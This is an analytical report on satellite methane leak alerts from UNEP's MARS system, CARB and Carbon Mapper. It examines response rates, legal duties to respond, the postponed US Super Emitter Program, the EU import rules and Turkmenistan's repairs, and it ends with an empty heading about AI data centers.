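The largest source that stopped in early 2026 is also a doubtful case. This flare in Iraq, apparently in the Zubair field, stopped emitting when the operators sent the gas to a newer facility. An alert may have encouraged them to do this sooner, but companies also replace old equipment for other reasons. Eni, the lead operator, did not confirm to Baker that it had closed this source.

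The evidence from Algeria is much better. The leak had lasted at least 25 years and stopped about four months after the alerts began, within weeks of the training course, so a coincidence seems unlikely. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say the feedback forms and the operators' public statements at COP29 confirmed that the operators had acted in response to MARS, though operators may want to please a UN agency.

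Alerts from groups other than MARS can also work. OGCI (2024) ran its own satellite campaign and reported that two operators, in Algeria and Kazakhstan, had stopped three persistent sources by October 2023, when MARS was still in its pilot phase. When several groups contact the same operator, it is harder to tell which one prompted a repair.

Comparing emissions before and after an alert would exaggerate the effect of MARS, because IMEO sends an alert when a source is emitting enough to detect, and many leaks end soon afterwards anyway. To isolate the effect, IMEO would need to compare these sources with similar ones whose operators have not received an alert.

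One way to test whether alerts stop leaks would be to take a set of long-lasting sources, alert the operators of a randomly chosen half immediately, and alert the rest 60 days later. Suppose that after 60 days, 30% of the leaks in the first group had stopped, compared with 20% in the second. The alerts would then account for about a third of the leaks that stopped in the first group. A difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance if each group had only 100 sources, but that would be very unlikely with 500.

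Delaying alerts for 60 days could leave repairable leaks running. At 2.7 tonnes an hour, a leak that an immediate alert would have stopped could release up to 3,900 tonnes in that time. IMEO could avoid this by using its existing data instead. It does not normally send alerts about plumes it finds too late, so it could compare how long those leaks lasted with how long similar leaks lasted after an alert. This would be less reliable than a random trial because the two groups might differ in other ways.

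Raunak and colleagues are studying more than 150 sources in Algeria, including how long the emissions last and what happens after alerts. Their summary does not describe a comparison group. New Energy World reports that countries with higher response rates tend to have more mitigation, but this doesn't show that alerts cause repairs. IMEO often learns about a repair from the response itself, so countries that reply more will tend to have more confirmed cases even if they repair no more leaks than others.

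For the same reason, the official count may miss repairs that nobody reported.

### What the 1.2 million tonnes measures

In May 2026, Baker reported that the 41 stopped sources "had released an estimated 1.2m t of methane since early 2023". Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026) gives the same figure for the sources' combined emissions and compares it with the annual emissions of nearly 24 million cars. In both articles, the figure refers to methane that escaped, not methane that the repairs prevented.

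Reports from COP31 blurred this difference. Sustainability Online wrote that action on methane was equivalent to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, and that the five new sources represented 125,000 tonnes of methane "addressed". EcoPortal said the five repairs had eliminated that amount. But UNEP seems to have reached 26 million by adding the figure for the new sources, nearly 2.5 million cars, to the earlier figure of nearly 24 million. If so, the 26 million figure also represents past emissions.

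Past emissions are a poor measure of success because slower repairs increase them. The leak in Alberta adds only 175 tonnes to the total because the operator fixed it in a week. If it had continued at the same rate for a year, it would have added about 9,100 tonnes.

How much methane a repair keeps out of the air depends on how long the leak would otherwise have lasted. At Hassi Messaoud, the source released about 49,000 tonnes between January 2023 and the day it stopped. If the leak would otherwise have continued at the same rate, the repair had prevented about 57,000 tonnes by mid-November 2026. At Zaggut, the alert came after the leak had ended, so it prevented nothing unless it led the operator to protect the flare from the wind.

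UNEP's figures suggest an upper limit on the total methane saving but don't allow a precise estimate. The 19 cases in the 2025 report averaged 2.7 tonnes an hour. Stopping all 46 sources would save about 1.1 million tonnes a year if they had all emitted at that rate and would otherwise have continued all year. The real saving must be smaller because some leaks were brief.

| | Million tonnes of methane a year |
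|---|---|
| Past emissions from the 41 sources, averaged over January 2023 to April 2026 | 0.36 |
| Upper limit on the saving from all 46 sources | 1.1 |
| Methane from oil and gas operations | 81 |
| All methane from fossil fuel operations | 124 |
| All energy-related methane, including bioenergy | 144 |

The last three rows use estimates by the IEA. Even the upper limit of the saving is only about 1.4% of the methane from oil and gas, and less than 1% of that from all fossil fuels. Fixing a few very large sources could raise the saving considerably. Stopping the offshore leak in Mexico would save as much methane each year as six repairs like the one in Algeria.

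## Alerts with a regulator behind them

IMEO has confirmed that methane emissions have stopped at only about 3% of the sources in its alerts, and it cannot make the other operators act. The obvious remedy is a law that requires operators to investigate alerts and report back, with a penalty for failing to do so. The United States adopted such a law in 2024 and then postponed it. California has had one for oil and gas companies since April 2024. Argentina's provinces rely instead on their general powers over the companies they license.

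The table counts each deadline from the day the operator receives the alert. The MARS rows use the IEA's voluntary timetable.

| Scheme | Who alerts the operator | Operator investigates | Operator reports | Who can punish silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS, Level 1 | A government official | Within 5 days | Within 10 days | Nobody, unless national law allows it |
| MARS, Level 2 | A government official | Within 10 days | Within 20 days | Nobody, unless national law allows it |
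| US Super Emitter Program (postponed) | The federal environment agency | Starts within 5 days | Within 15 days | The same agency |
| California, oil and gas | The state air regulator | Within 5 days | Within 8 days | The same regulator |

If the compressor station from the earlier example leaked 3.6 tonnes of methane an hour until its report was due, it would release about 690 tonnes under California's rule and 1,730 under Level 2.

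### The US Super Emitter Program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the Super Emitter Program on 8 March 2024, as part of a wider methane rule for the oil and gas industry. The programme lets outside observers, such as satellite companies and research groups, report large leaks. An observer needs a certificate from EPA and must use a remote-sensing method that the agency has approved. It can report any release of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour, the usual threshold for a super-emitter, within 15 days of detecting it.

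EPA checks the report and forwards it to the operator, which must start investigating within five days and send EPA its findings within 15. The programme itself requires only this investigation and report, and any duty to repair comes from the rule's other standards, which vary by type of equipment. A company that ignored a notice would break the Clean Air Act, which allows fines of more than $120,000 a day.

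Nobody knows how well this would work, because EPA postponed the programme. In March 2025 its administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced a review of the whole 2024 rule, and Reuters' *US will rescind policy targeting oil and gas industry methane leaks* (2026) reports that the Trump administration delayed the programme until 2027. On 27 October 2026, EPA proposed to rescind the programme, along with the requirement for states to set up equivalents.

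Colman and colleagues report that President Trump told a rally in Texas that evening he was "officially terminating" the methane regulations. He had not legally done so, because a proposal doesn't change the regulations until EPA has considered the public's comments and issued a final rule. EPA scheduled hearings for 16 and 17 November, according to its *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026). It then moved the comment deadline from 16 to 18 December, as Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026) reported on 5 December.

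The programme therefore remains part of federal law, but its duties do not yet bind anyone. If EPA has not issued a final rule by the time the postponement ends in 2027, the duties will take effect unless the agency delays them again.

Reuters also reported that rescinding the programme would save $45 billion a year. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives $45 billion as the saving from the whole proposal, which would also change the rules for flaring, small wells and control devices. It does not describe the saving as annual or give a separate figure for the Super Emitter Program. It also puts the cost of the 2024 regulations at $18 billion, well below what EPA expects to save by changing them. The $45 billion may cover a longer period or include the value of extra oil and gas production.

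### California's rule and its satellites

The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), looks for leaks itself using satellite data it buys under contract, so a campaign group or a rival company cannot start a case.

The California Code of Regulations' *Remotely Detected Emission Plumes* sets out the procedure for oil and gas sites. The detection technology must be approved by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), have pixels of 30 metres or less, produce an image of the plume and deliver the data within 72 hours. CARB then has seven business days to email the operator the coordinates, the image, and the date and time of the detection.

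The operator must inspect the site within five days, using an infrared camera or a handheld detector. Its staff can stop when they find the source or have checked all the operator's equipment within 100 metres. If the operator has records showing that it was releasing gas at that moment, for example for maintenance, it can report that instead of inspecting. Otherwise it must send CARB the results within 72 hours of the inspection.

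California's rule also requires repairs, which the federal programme leaves to other standards. Operators must repair leaking components, such as valves, by deadlines that depend on the leak. They have two days from discovery to fix an unintentional release from anything else. CARB can grant more time.

Companies that break California's methane regulation can face fines, though some fines are small. In April 2026, one company paid $10,302 over leaks that CARB staff had found at a gas plant, according to CARB's *California Resources Corporation, for the Elk Hills Gas Plant Settlement*. At a gas price of $3 per million British thermal units, a leak of one tonne an hour wastes gas worth that amount in less than three days. The case did not involve an ignored alert, so it is only a rough guide to the penalty for ignoring one.

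CARB began receiving satellite detections in May 2025. Planet Labs operates the satellite, and Carbon Mapper, an American non-profit, finds the plumes. According to CARB's *California’s methane satellite helps stop 10 large leaks*, the satellite passes over the state four or five times a week, which lets the agency check whether a repair has worked.

The scheme had helped stop 50 large leaks by late October 2026, 20 at oil and gas sites and 30 at landfills. The governor's office gave that count in a statement that Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026) republished. In one case in August, an operator in the Midway-Sunset oil field traced a plume to a joint on top of a storage tank and repaired it the same day.

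CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project Fact Sheet* (2026) reports 83 successful scans between May and December 2025 and more than $800,000 of gas saved, but not how many operators CARB contacted or how many replied. Outsiders may be able to work out a response rate from the agency's public dashboard of notices and repairs.

Most of the leaks that stopped were at landfills, which the oil and gas rule does not cover. KQED's *California Adopts Tougher Methane Rule for Landfills to Curb Planetary Warming* reported that new rules will "eventually" require landfill operators to act on satellite detections. Until then, CARB relies on "voluntary dialogue with operators" at landfills, as its staff put it in *From Detection to Mitigation* (Phillips, Yang and colleagues, 2026). At least some of the 30 landfill repairs probably resulted from that dialogue.

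### Operators who answered before they had to

The best figures on responses in California come from before the law required operators to respond. Aircraft searched parts of the state for methane in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and CARB emailed the operators of the oil and gas sites and landfills where it found plumes. It asked them to inspect the site, repair any leak and report back. CARB's *Summary Report of the 2020, 2021, and 2023 Airborne Methane Plume Mapping* (2024) records the outcomes of the 245 notices.

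| Result | Oil and gas | Landfills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator did not reply | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Operator searched but found no source | 28 | 9 | 37 |
| Operator found a leak it had not known about and stopped it | 58 | 39 | 97 |
| Normal operation within the rules | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Maintenance or another permitted short event | 30 | 37 | 67 |
| Total notices | 147 | 98 | 245 |

Operators answered 94% of the notices, and almost 99% of those about oil and gas. IMEO's rate for 2025 was 12%.

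In 2020, CARB contacted only companies that had volunteered for the study, which could have inflated the response rate. It dropped this condition in 2021 and 2023 and did not tell companies which sites the aircraft would fly over. The response rate for those two years was still 93% overall, with 98% for oil and gas and 84% for landfills.

CARB may also have been easier to satisfy than IMEO, which requires information about the event, because a company that searched and found nothing had little to report. But even if all 37 such replies count as failures, the rate is 79%.

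UNEP designed MARS on the assumption that many companies would fix their leaks if someone told them. In California, 40% of the notices revealed a leak that the operator had not known about, and operators stopped all 97 of these leaks. At oil and gas sites, the median time from detection to repair was eight days. These companies already had to inspect their equipment regularly, so operators in countries without such a rule may know even less about their leaks.

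It was easy for these companies to reply because the notice went straight to them, on average about five days after the detection, and because CARB had good records of who owned what. Software matched each plume to a list of likely operators in 10 to 20 seconds, and an analyst chose from the list. In 2021 and 2023, the agency found owners for all but seven sources.

No law required the companies to answer, but they also knew that CARB, unlike UNEP, could inspect them and fine them for other breaches. By 2023 they had a further reason to cooperate, since CARB was preparing the rule that would make replies compulsory.

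### Argentina's provinces

Under Argentina's constitution, the provinces own the natural resources in their territory. A province decides which companies may drill, collects royalties from them and supervises their work. It can also lose income when companies release gas they could have sold.

Because four provinces have their own focal points, a MARS alert may reach the government that licensed the company. If the province follows the IEA's timetable, the company has 10 days to reply about a Level 1 leak, 20 for Level 2 and 30 for Level 3.

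Neuquén's permit rule for venting applies whether or not a satellite detects the plume, so officials there don't need a special law about alerts to ask to see the permit.

Regulators can also inspect sites to check a company's account. In one case, an inspection contradicted a company's initial reports, and the province ordered it to stop venting.

IMEO's formula could have counted the company's first account as a response, because an explanation of the emissions doesn't have to be true to count. Without the inspection, Neuquén would have had the same response rate, and the company might have kept venting. Authority over operators may therefore improve the honesty of responses more than it increases their number.

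Argentina's response rate is close to 100%, but this is weaker evidence that a regulator's authority gets alerts answered in the first place. The country may have received only a few alerts, and Brazil, Mexico, Oman and Yemen have similar rates under quite different arrangements.

### Carbon Mapper's 460 notices

Carbon Mapper also contacts companies itself. Colman and colleagues report that it sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies running super-emitting sites in 13 US states, and that about half of the recipients replied. Carbon Mapper's chief executive, Riley Duren, told Colman and colleagues that states use different incentives and punishments to get companies to fix leaks, that many states lack staff, and that the absence of a national policy does not help.

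If Duren is right about incentives, companies in states with stricter rules should reply more often. Carbon Mapper could test this by publishing its reply rate for each state, but the reported figures do not break down the notices by state or by the companies' legal duties.

It is unclear whether any of the 460 notices went to companies with a duty to respond. California has the only US methane enforcement scheme that uses satellites, according to Colman and colleagues, and they mention Carbon Mapper's work there separately. If the 460 exclude California, about half of the companies replied without any duty to answer a satellite notice. If they include it, the reply rate could be much higher in California than elsewhere. Suppose 100 of the notices went to Californian companies and 95% of those got a reply. The rate in the other 12 states would then be about 38%.

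Either figure is far above MARS's 2% response rate in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because Carbon Mapper may count a brief acknowledgement as a reply and its notices are from a different year. Still, the companies work in the same country under the same federal law, and many probably have the same equipment.

One likely reason for the gap is that Carbon Mapper writes to every company directly, whereas IMEO does so only for some. Some American operators may never have seen the IMEO alerts that are counted as unanswered.

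### A reporting duty that few companies seem to follow

New Mexico requires oil and gas companies to report pollution from their sites to the state without waiting for a notice, but a legal duty like this can achieve little when nobody checks compliance. Earthworks and another campaign group compared the companies' reports with satellite images of the state's part of the Permian Basin, the most productive oil and gas region in the country. They linked 166 large plumes between January 2025 and April 2026 to 121 facilities.

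*New Mexico Super Emitter Program Would Hold Oil & Gas Accountable* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that only 2% of the plumes at sites with a permit matched a report of excess emissions. Among facilities that file monthly venting and flaring data, 47% reported venting no gas in the month when a satellite detected a plume.

Earthworks is campaigning for a stricter rule, and the comparison probably overstates how many companies broke the law. Some releases are within permit limits and do not have to be reported as excess emissions. A company that did not know about a leak could also have reported zero venting in good faith. But permitted releases alone do not easily explain a match rate of 2%, since they accounted for about 40% of the notices in California.

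A company in New Mexico has to notice and report its own leak, and if it doesn't, the state may never find out. In California, by contrast, the regulator already has an image of the plume when it asks a company about a leak, so it can easily tell if the company doesn't respond.

New Mexico may soon have both kinds of duty. Its Environmental Improvement Board scheduled a hearing on a state super-emitter programme for 1 to 8 December 2026. With its own programme, the state could act on satellite reports even if EPA abolishes the federal scheme.

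### Whether a duty raises the response rate

The available figures do not show whether response rates are highest where the law requires an answer, as would be expected if legal duties explained the differences between these schemes.

| Alerts | Legal duty on operators to respond | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| MARS, all countries, 2025 | In few countries, if any | 12% |
| MARS, United States, 2025 | No federal duty in force | 2% |
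| MARS, Argentina, 2025 | Provinces have general powers | Close to 100% |
| Carbon Mapper, 13 US states, 2026 | Unclear, probably none for most | About 50% |
| CARB, landfills, 2021 and 2023 | No | 84% |
| CARB, oil and gas, 2021 and 2023 | No | 98% |
| CARB, oil and gas, since April 2024 | Yes | No figure |
| US Super Emitter Program | Yes, but postponed | No figure |

The two schemes with a specific duty have no published response rate. Among the schemes with a known number of alerts, the highest response rate came from companies in California, which were free to ignore the alerts. A specific duty is therefore not necessary for a high response rate. However, a regulator already supervised these companies and knew their addresses.

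CARB had staff, software and ownership records ready to handle methane alerts, and it could divide the work among 36 operators. A light workload cannot explain California's success, since CARB sent 128 notices after a single campaign of 15 flying days in 2023, not far below the number of sources that IMEO raised with Turkmenistan in all of 2025. Wealth alone cannot explain it either, since the rest of the United States is also rich and MARS gets a 2% response there.

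CARB's aircraft could also detect smaller leaks, down to 5 to 10 kilograms an hour, while the satellites behind most MARS alerts cannot reliably detect leaks below a tonne an hour. Small leaks tend to be cheaper to fix, so a company has less reason to hide them. In California in 2023, one operator found a leak of about 200 kilograms an hour in a gas line and repaired it the same day, whereas a corroded pipeline in the desert could take months to repair.

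A duty to respond could still speed up replies, which a response rate doesn't measure. California's oil and gas companies already answered nearly every alert, but in 2021 and 2023 the median company took 12 days to reply and the slowest took 38. The law now allows eight days. A deadline could make a larger difference for landfills, which had a median of 52 days, with three taking more than 200.

California could measure the effect of its oil and gas duty by comparing oil and gas companies with landfills. The duty began in April 2024, and landfills had no equivalent. If oil and gas companies have cut their reply times since 2023 and landfills have not, the duty is the most likely cause. CARB would need to allow for its switch from aircraft to satellites, which find larger leaks, but that switch affected both industries.

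New Mexico could provide another test. The Permian Basin spans New Mexico and Texas, and some companies operate in both states. If New Mexico adopts its programme and Texas does not, Carbon Mapper could compare how often operators in each state reply to the same kind of notice. With 100 notices in each state, a difference between reply rates of 50% and 70% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports the narrower claim that operators usually answer when an alert goes directly to them and comes from an authority they already have to deal with. UNEP could send more alerts straight to companies, but only governments can provide that authority.

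### What the industry objects to

EPA gives three reasons for abolishing the Super Emitter Program: it has unspecified "legal concerns", it doubts whether the programme is necessary, and it says other practices already give operators timely information about large leaks.

The usual legal objection is that Congress gave enforcement of the Clean Air Act to EPA and the states, not to private groups with satellites. EPA had tried to meet this objection in 2024. Its original proposal would have had observers send their reports directly to companies. Under the final rule, the reports go to EPA, which decides whether to pass them on, and only EPA can require a company to answer. California avoids most of the problem by buying the data and sending every notice itself.

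CARB's results are good evidence that companies don't already know about all their leaks. Oil and gas companies in California had to survey their equipment for leaks before the flights, but they still learned of a leak they had missed from 58 of the 147 notices. Most inspections happen a few times a year, so a valve that fails the day after one can leak for weeks. Some large companies pay for frequent monitoring by aircraft or satellite and may learn less from an outside alert.

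The same results support another complaint, that alerts waste companies' time. CARB sent one notice about a release that the rules allowed for every unknown leak its notices uncovered. In a further 15% of cases, the operator searched and found nothing, either because the leak had stopped or there had never been one. A few such searches could burden a small company with one maintenance crew. California's rule reduces this burden by accepting maintenance records in place of an inspection. A higher threshold would also mean fewer searches, but smaller leaks would be missed.

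Politicians object most often to the cost of the Super Emitter Program, and this objection is the hardest to judge because EPA has not said what the program would cost by itself. Sending someone to look at a compressor station costs little compared with rebuilding a flare system, and most of the proposal's savings probably come from its other parts. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents US producers, welcomed the proposal as a step towards a "more workable approach". Mahyar Sorour of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Reuters that it was a "giveaway to fossil fuel executives".

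Companies also dislike the publicity. Antoine Halff, a co-founder of the methane-tracking firm Kayrros, told Colman and colleagues that some had resisted what they saw as naming and shaming. Their objection is fair when the plume comes from permitted maintenance, because a satellite image can make a lawful release look like negligence. CARB waits 30 days before publishing a plume, according to its *California Satellite Methane Project*, and its dashboard shows what action followed. A company that replies within those 30 days can have its explanation published with the image.

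## Publicity, buyers and money as sources of pressure

Few governments that receive MARS alerts supervise their operators as closely as California does. Even when no regulator requires it, an operator may fix a leak to avoid bad publicity, to keep a customer, or because someone helps with the work. IMEO now publishes a list of the largest sources, the EU has passed a law on imported fuel, and UNEP has found a donor to help governments respond.

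### The monthly list of the 50 largest sources

Around May 2026, as New Energy World reported, IMEO began publishing a monthly list of the 50 largest methane sources that satellites have detected.

UNEP documents a measure called persistency-weighted flux alongside the list, so the ranking probably uses it. The measure seems to adjust a source's emission rate for how often it emits. If so, a flare that released 20 tonnes an hour but appeared in only 10% of observations would count as 2 tonnes an hour. A pipeline that leaked 5 tonnes an hour and appeared in 90% of observations would count as 4.5 and rank higher.

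*Spotlight on the Top 25 Plumes in '25* (Stop Methane Project, 2025) instead ranks oil and gas sources by the highest hourly rate in Carbon Mapper's data. The flare would come first on that list even if the operator had relit it the same day. A ranking that accounts for how persistently a source emits is more useful for choosing which sites to repair.

A short list of the largest plumes can cover a substantial share of the methane. Visualizing Energy's *Satellite detection of methane plumes, 2022-2024* counted 3,946 plumes in 2024, and the largest 50 accounted for 18% of the combined emission rate. About half of those 50 came from waste sites, where repairs are rarely as simple as replacing a valve. Envirotec's *UN satellite methane monitoring will now include landfills and coal mines* (2026) names a landfill near Santiago, Chile, as the largest human-made source yet detected.

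According to UNEP's *Eye on Methane Data Platform*, the source that ranked 49th in April had left the list by June because of successful mitigation. This is weak evidence that the list itself leads operators to cut emissions. Many repairs take months, so the operator may have started work before IMEO published the ranking. Another source moves up whenever one leaves, so the number of departures is also a poor measure of total emissions.

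### Whether naming polluters changes what they emit

The list is so new that nobody seems to have measured its effect. Older evidence comes from the United States, where factories have had to publish their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most after the disclosures later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

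Methane may be different, because many of the largest sources belong to state companies that have no share price to protect. The American factories also reported their own figures, so some of the reductions may have come only from changes in reporting, which would not affect satellite measurements.

Publicity also works only if the government cares about it. The United States received 138 alerts in the year to August 2026 and answered none, as Aris reported in *Turkmenistan starts plugging its methane mega-leaks* (2026). Iran, Russia and China answered none either, although IMEO publishes its detections in all four countries. Under the previous US administration, which worked with MARS, an operator in New Mexico stopped a small leak by repairing a safety valve.

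Halff said some companies resist naming and shaming, and it could also make them defensive. A manager who expects press coverage may pass the alert to a lawyer instead of an engineer, and the lawyer may advise saying nothing.

IMEO could test this by comparing the sources ranked 41st to 50th with those that just missed the list. The two groups should be similar apart from the publicity. Fewer replies from the listed operators would give the complaint some support, while faster repairs would show that the list was working. One month would provide too few cases, but a year or two might be enough.

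### What the EU must do about a leak abroad

The EU's methane regulation, 2024/1787, took effect in August 2024. It covers oil, gas and coal produced in the EU and, unusually, fuel the EU imports. The regulation defines a super-emitting event as a source, or a group of closely connected sources at a site, emitting more than 100 kilograms of methane an hour. The event can be anywhere in the world.

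The regulation gave the European Commission until 5 February 2026 to set up a "rapid reaction mechanism" for these events, and until 5 August to set up a public monitoring tool that uses satellite data. When the Commission learns of a super-emitting event outside the EU, it must:

- promptly notify the government of the country and, where feasible, the producer
- ask what happened, what they are doing to stop it and how long that will take
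- make "all necessary contacts" to obtain and verify the answer
- keep the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, informed about the notices and any repairs.

This is close to what IMEO already does, and the Commission could rely on MARS because the regulation lets it use existing international tools. The arrangement also shares the main weakness of MARS, because foreign governments have no duty to answer the questions the Commission is required to ask.

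Suppliers that don't respond to alerts could still come under pressure from buyers, because the European Commission must publish a "methane performance profile" of each country and producer that supplies the EU. Each profile must include an analysis of super-emitting events and how the country or producer dealt with them, so a European buyer could see which suppliers ignore their leaks. The first profiles were due by August 2026, but they depend on a database that was due in February and that the Commission later scheduled for September, according to its *Methane emissions* page.

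### What importers must show

The regulation puts more direct pressure on importers. Under contracts signed or renewed since 4 August 2024, they will have to show that the producer monitors and reports its methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's. They can do this with independently verified reports at the fifth level of OGMP 2.0, or by buying from a country whose rules the Commission has accepted as equivalent. For older contracts, importers need only make "all reasonable efforts".

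Importers must later report the methane intensity of the fuel, which is the methane emitted per unit of fuel produced. For new contracts, they will eventually have to prove that this intensity is below a maximum set by the Commission. Member states can fine a company up to 20% of its annual turnover for breaking these rules, provided the penalty does not endanger energy supplies.

None of this requires a producer to answer an alert, but a large leak could make its gas harder to sell. The compressor station that leaks 3.6 tonnes an hour would release about 31,500 tonnes in a year. For a company producing a billion cubic metres of gas a year, or about 680,000 tonnes, that would be 4.6% of production. Stopping the leak could decide whether such a company meets the limit.

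For a company that produces 50 billion cubic metres, the same leak is 0.09% of production. The regulation assesses intensity by producer, so a very large company could leave the leak unrepaired and still have a low average. The rules therefore put the most pressure on small producers and on companies with many leaks.

### The two-year delay

The EU postponed these requirements before most of them took effect. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission provides clarity on how to effectively implement EU rules* (2026) recommended that member states suspend penalties from 2027 to 2029. Most member states had not set any penalties, although the regulation required them to do so by August 2025.

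In October the Commission proposed a one-year delay. Colman and colleagues report that later that month the Parliament voted for a three-year delay. On 6 November the member states backed one year, and on 19 November negotiators settled on two.

| Importers must | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the producer's monitoring is equivalent | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Report methane intensity | 5 August 2028 | 5 August 2030 |
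| Show that intensity is below the maximum | 5 August 2030 | 5 August 2031 |

The first two new dates come from The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). The third comes from Votemap's *Deferral of obligations under the Methane Emissions Regulation*, an AI-written page that gives 31 May 2030 for the first requirement. That date may be the deadline for importers' first reports covering 2029.

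The Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, with 31 abstentions. The Council still had to formally approve it, and negotiators expected the change to take effect before the end of the year. By January 2028, the Commission must review how the regulation is working, which gives opponents another chance to seek changes before the import rules begin.

Supporters of the delay pointed to the war in the Middle East, which had reduced oil and gas supplies and raised prices. Refiners and importers warned that up to 43% of the EU's gas imports and 87% of its crude oil imports might not comply in 2027–29, Argus Media reported. Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the Parliament, replied that independent studies had found enough compliant gas on the market to supply the EU twice over.

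Both could be right, since an importer may be tied to a non-compliant supplier while compliant gas is for sale elsewhere. It is less clear why a delay was necessary if member states were not going to fine anyone. The industry argued that the Commission's recommendation was not binding, so companies still faced a legal risk. *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the Commission "bowed to pressure" from industry and producer countries.

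The delay weakens the case for paying for repairs now. Halff told Colman and colleagues that even large companies that had already invested in reducing methane were losing interest in certifying their gas as low-emission. The reported changes do not affect the Commission's duty to notify governments about large leaks, but until at least 2029 its notices will have little more force than UNEP's.

### The Bloomberg programme and the 80% target

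In June 2026, UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced a programme meant to raise the global response rate from 13% to 80% by 2030. Ten countries had already reached 80%. UNEP plans to train officials, help national oil companies, bring governments together by region and make its data easier to use.

UNEP said that rapid mitigation would need financial support from governments, industry and philanthropies, but it did not give a budget in its announcement or mention a fund for repairs. The programme could therefore help a ministry that does not know how to handle an alert, but it may do little for Yemen's oil company, which has been looking for money to finish replacing its valves.

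The target will be hard to reach unless the countries that receive the most alerts answer more of them. Turkmenistan left about 154 unanswered in the year to August 2026, and the United States 138. If IMEO counted those alerts by source, and between 1,020 and 1,300 sources worldwide received alerts, as in 2025, the two countries left 22% to 29% of all alerted sources unanswered. The global rate could then not reach 80% unless at least one of them answered more. IMEO is also adding data from Carbon Mapper's satellites, which will probably increase the number of alerts.

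UNEP says it wants the causes of emissions "investigated and put on a path to mitigation", but it can make progress towards its target by getting replies. The figures Aris reports show how much getting a reply can differ from getting emissions investigated and mitigated.

| Country | Alerts, year to August 2026 | Answered | Confirmed repairs by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkmenistan | 192 | About 20% | 8 |
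| United States | 138 | None | 1 |
| Kazakhstan | 38 | No figure | 8 |
| Mexico | 23 | All | None |

Mexico met the target without completing a repair, while Turkmenistan completed eight repairs but was far below the target. The repairs date back to 2024, so dividing them by one year's alerts would not give a repair rate.

The target could also lead officials to favour the easiest cases. If a country had 80 brief, permitted releases and 20 continuing leaks, it could reach the target by explaining the 80 releases, without stopping any of the leaks.

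One reasonable argument for still counting replies is that an official can control whether a reply goes out, but not whether the oil company has the money for a new pipeline. Giulia Ferrini, the head of IMEO, links the high response rates in Yemen, Argentina and Oman to major emissions cuts, according to Energy Connects' *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings*.

The IEA gives her some support, reporting that satellites detected fewer super-emitting events in Argentina in 2025. But they also detected fewer in Algeria, which the IEA and UNEP don't list among the countries with near-perfect response rates. A government may both answer alerts and cut emissions because it already takes methane seriously.

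UNEP could keep the 80% target and add another for repairs, such as the share of persistent sources that stop emitting within a year of the first alert. A country could not meet the repair target by explaining its short releases.

António Guterres has asked every country to answer 80% of the alerts it receives. Channel Africa reported him as saying that "the age of voluntary action is over", but a government that misses the target faces no penalty.

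### Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan has faced all of these pressures. It has some of the world's largest gas reserves, and for years it ignored leaks because it had gas to spare. In August 2026, it had three of the six largest leaks MARS had detected in the previous six months, and nine of the 50 largest. Since 2024, its operators have repaired corroded pipes, faulty wells and failing flares.

| Date | Event |
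|---|---|
| March and May 2023 | The Guardian reports that Turkmenistan has more super-emitting leaks than any other country, and that methane from its two main fields warms the planet more than the UK's carbon emissions |
| December 2023 | Turkmenistan joins the Global Methane Pledge |
| August 2024 | The EU's methane regulation takes effect |
| November 2024 | UNEP records the first two leaks as stopped |
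| Over the following year | Three more leaks stop |
| February 2026 | Two leaks stop at Dauletabad, one of the largest gas fields |
| March 2026 | A repair to a corroded pipeline in Lebap Province stops the eighth |

The order of events suggests that press attention mattered. People in Ashgabat, the capital, described the coverage as decisive in getting officials to deal with the UN and the EU. Their account deserves some caution because these people were unnamed and the claim appears to come from the Guardian's report on the effect of its own journalism. MARS also began sending alerts in 2023, so the publicity and the UN's involvement grew at the same time.

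Export hopes are a weaker explanation for the repairs so far. Most of Turkmenistan's gas exports go to China. A small amount reached Turkey in 2025 through an exchange with Iran, but nobody has built the pipeline across the Caspian Sea that could carry large volumes to Europe. The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026) reports that the government has discussed methane regulation with the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, which says officials want to understand the EU's import standards. This shows interest in a future market, but no known sale depended on fixing these eight leaks.

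UNEP's alerts gave the state companies the locations of the leaks, and its analysts checked that the methane had stopped. But the United States received the same kind of alerts and answered none in the past year, so good data alone was probably not enough. The most likely explanation is that publicity persuaded the government to deal with the UN, and its companies then used the alerts to find the leaks. State ownership may also have helped, since the government could order repairs without a separate regulator.

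The effect on Turkmenistan's total emissions is still small. If the eight sources had each emitted all year at 2.7 tonnes an hour, the average rate for the cases in UNEP's 2025 report, stopping them would cut emissions by about 190,000 tonnes a year. That is at most about a tenth of the emissions that the IEA's estimates imply for the country's oil and gas industry. The IEA found that emissions from Turkmenistan's super-emitters grew by more than 15% a year between 2020 and 2023. Demeter called the repairs an "incredible first step", but "not yet a breakthrough in the overall magnitude of emissions".

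The government has not become much more responsive either. It answered about 38 alerts in the year to August 2026, compared with about 36 in 2025. The repairs may therefore reflect a few decisions about particular sites rather than a new routine for handling alerts.

The EU's delay will roughly test how much export hopes matter. If those hopes have been an important motive for repairs, repairs should slow in 2027 and 2028 unless the government makes progress on a route to Europe. If repairs continue at the same pace, UNEP's help and the publicity are more likely to be driving them.

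## What the record implies for watching AI data centers from outside

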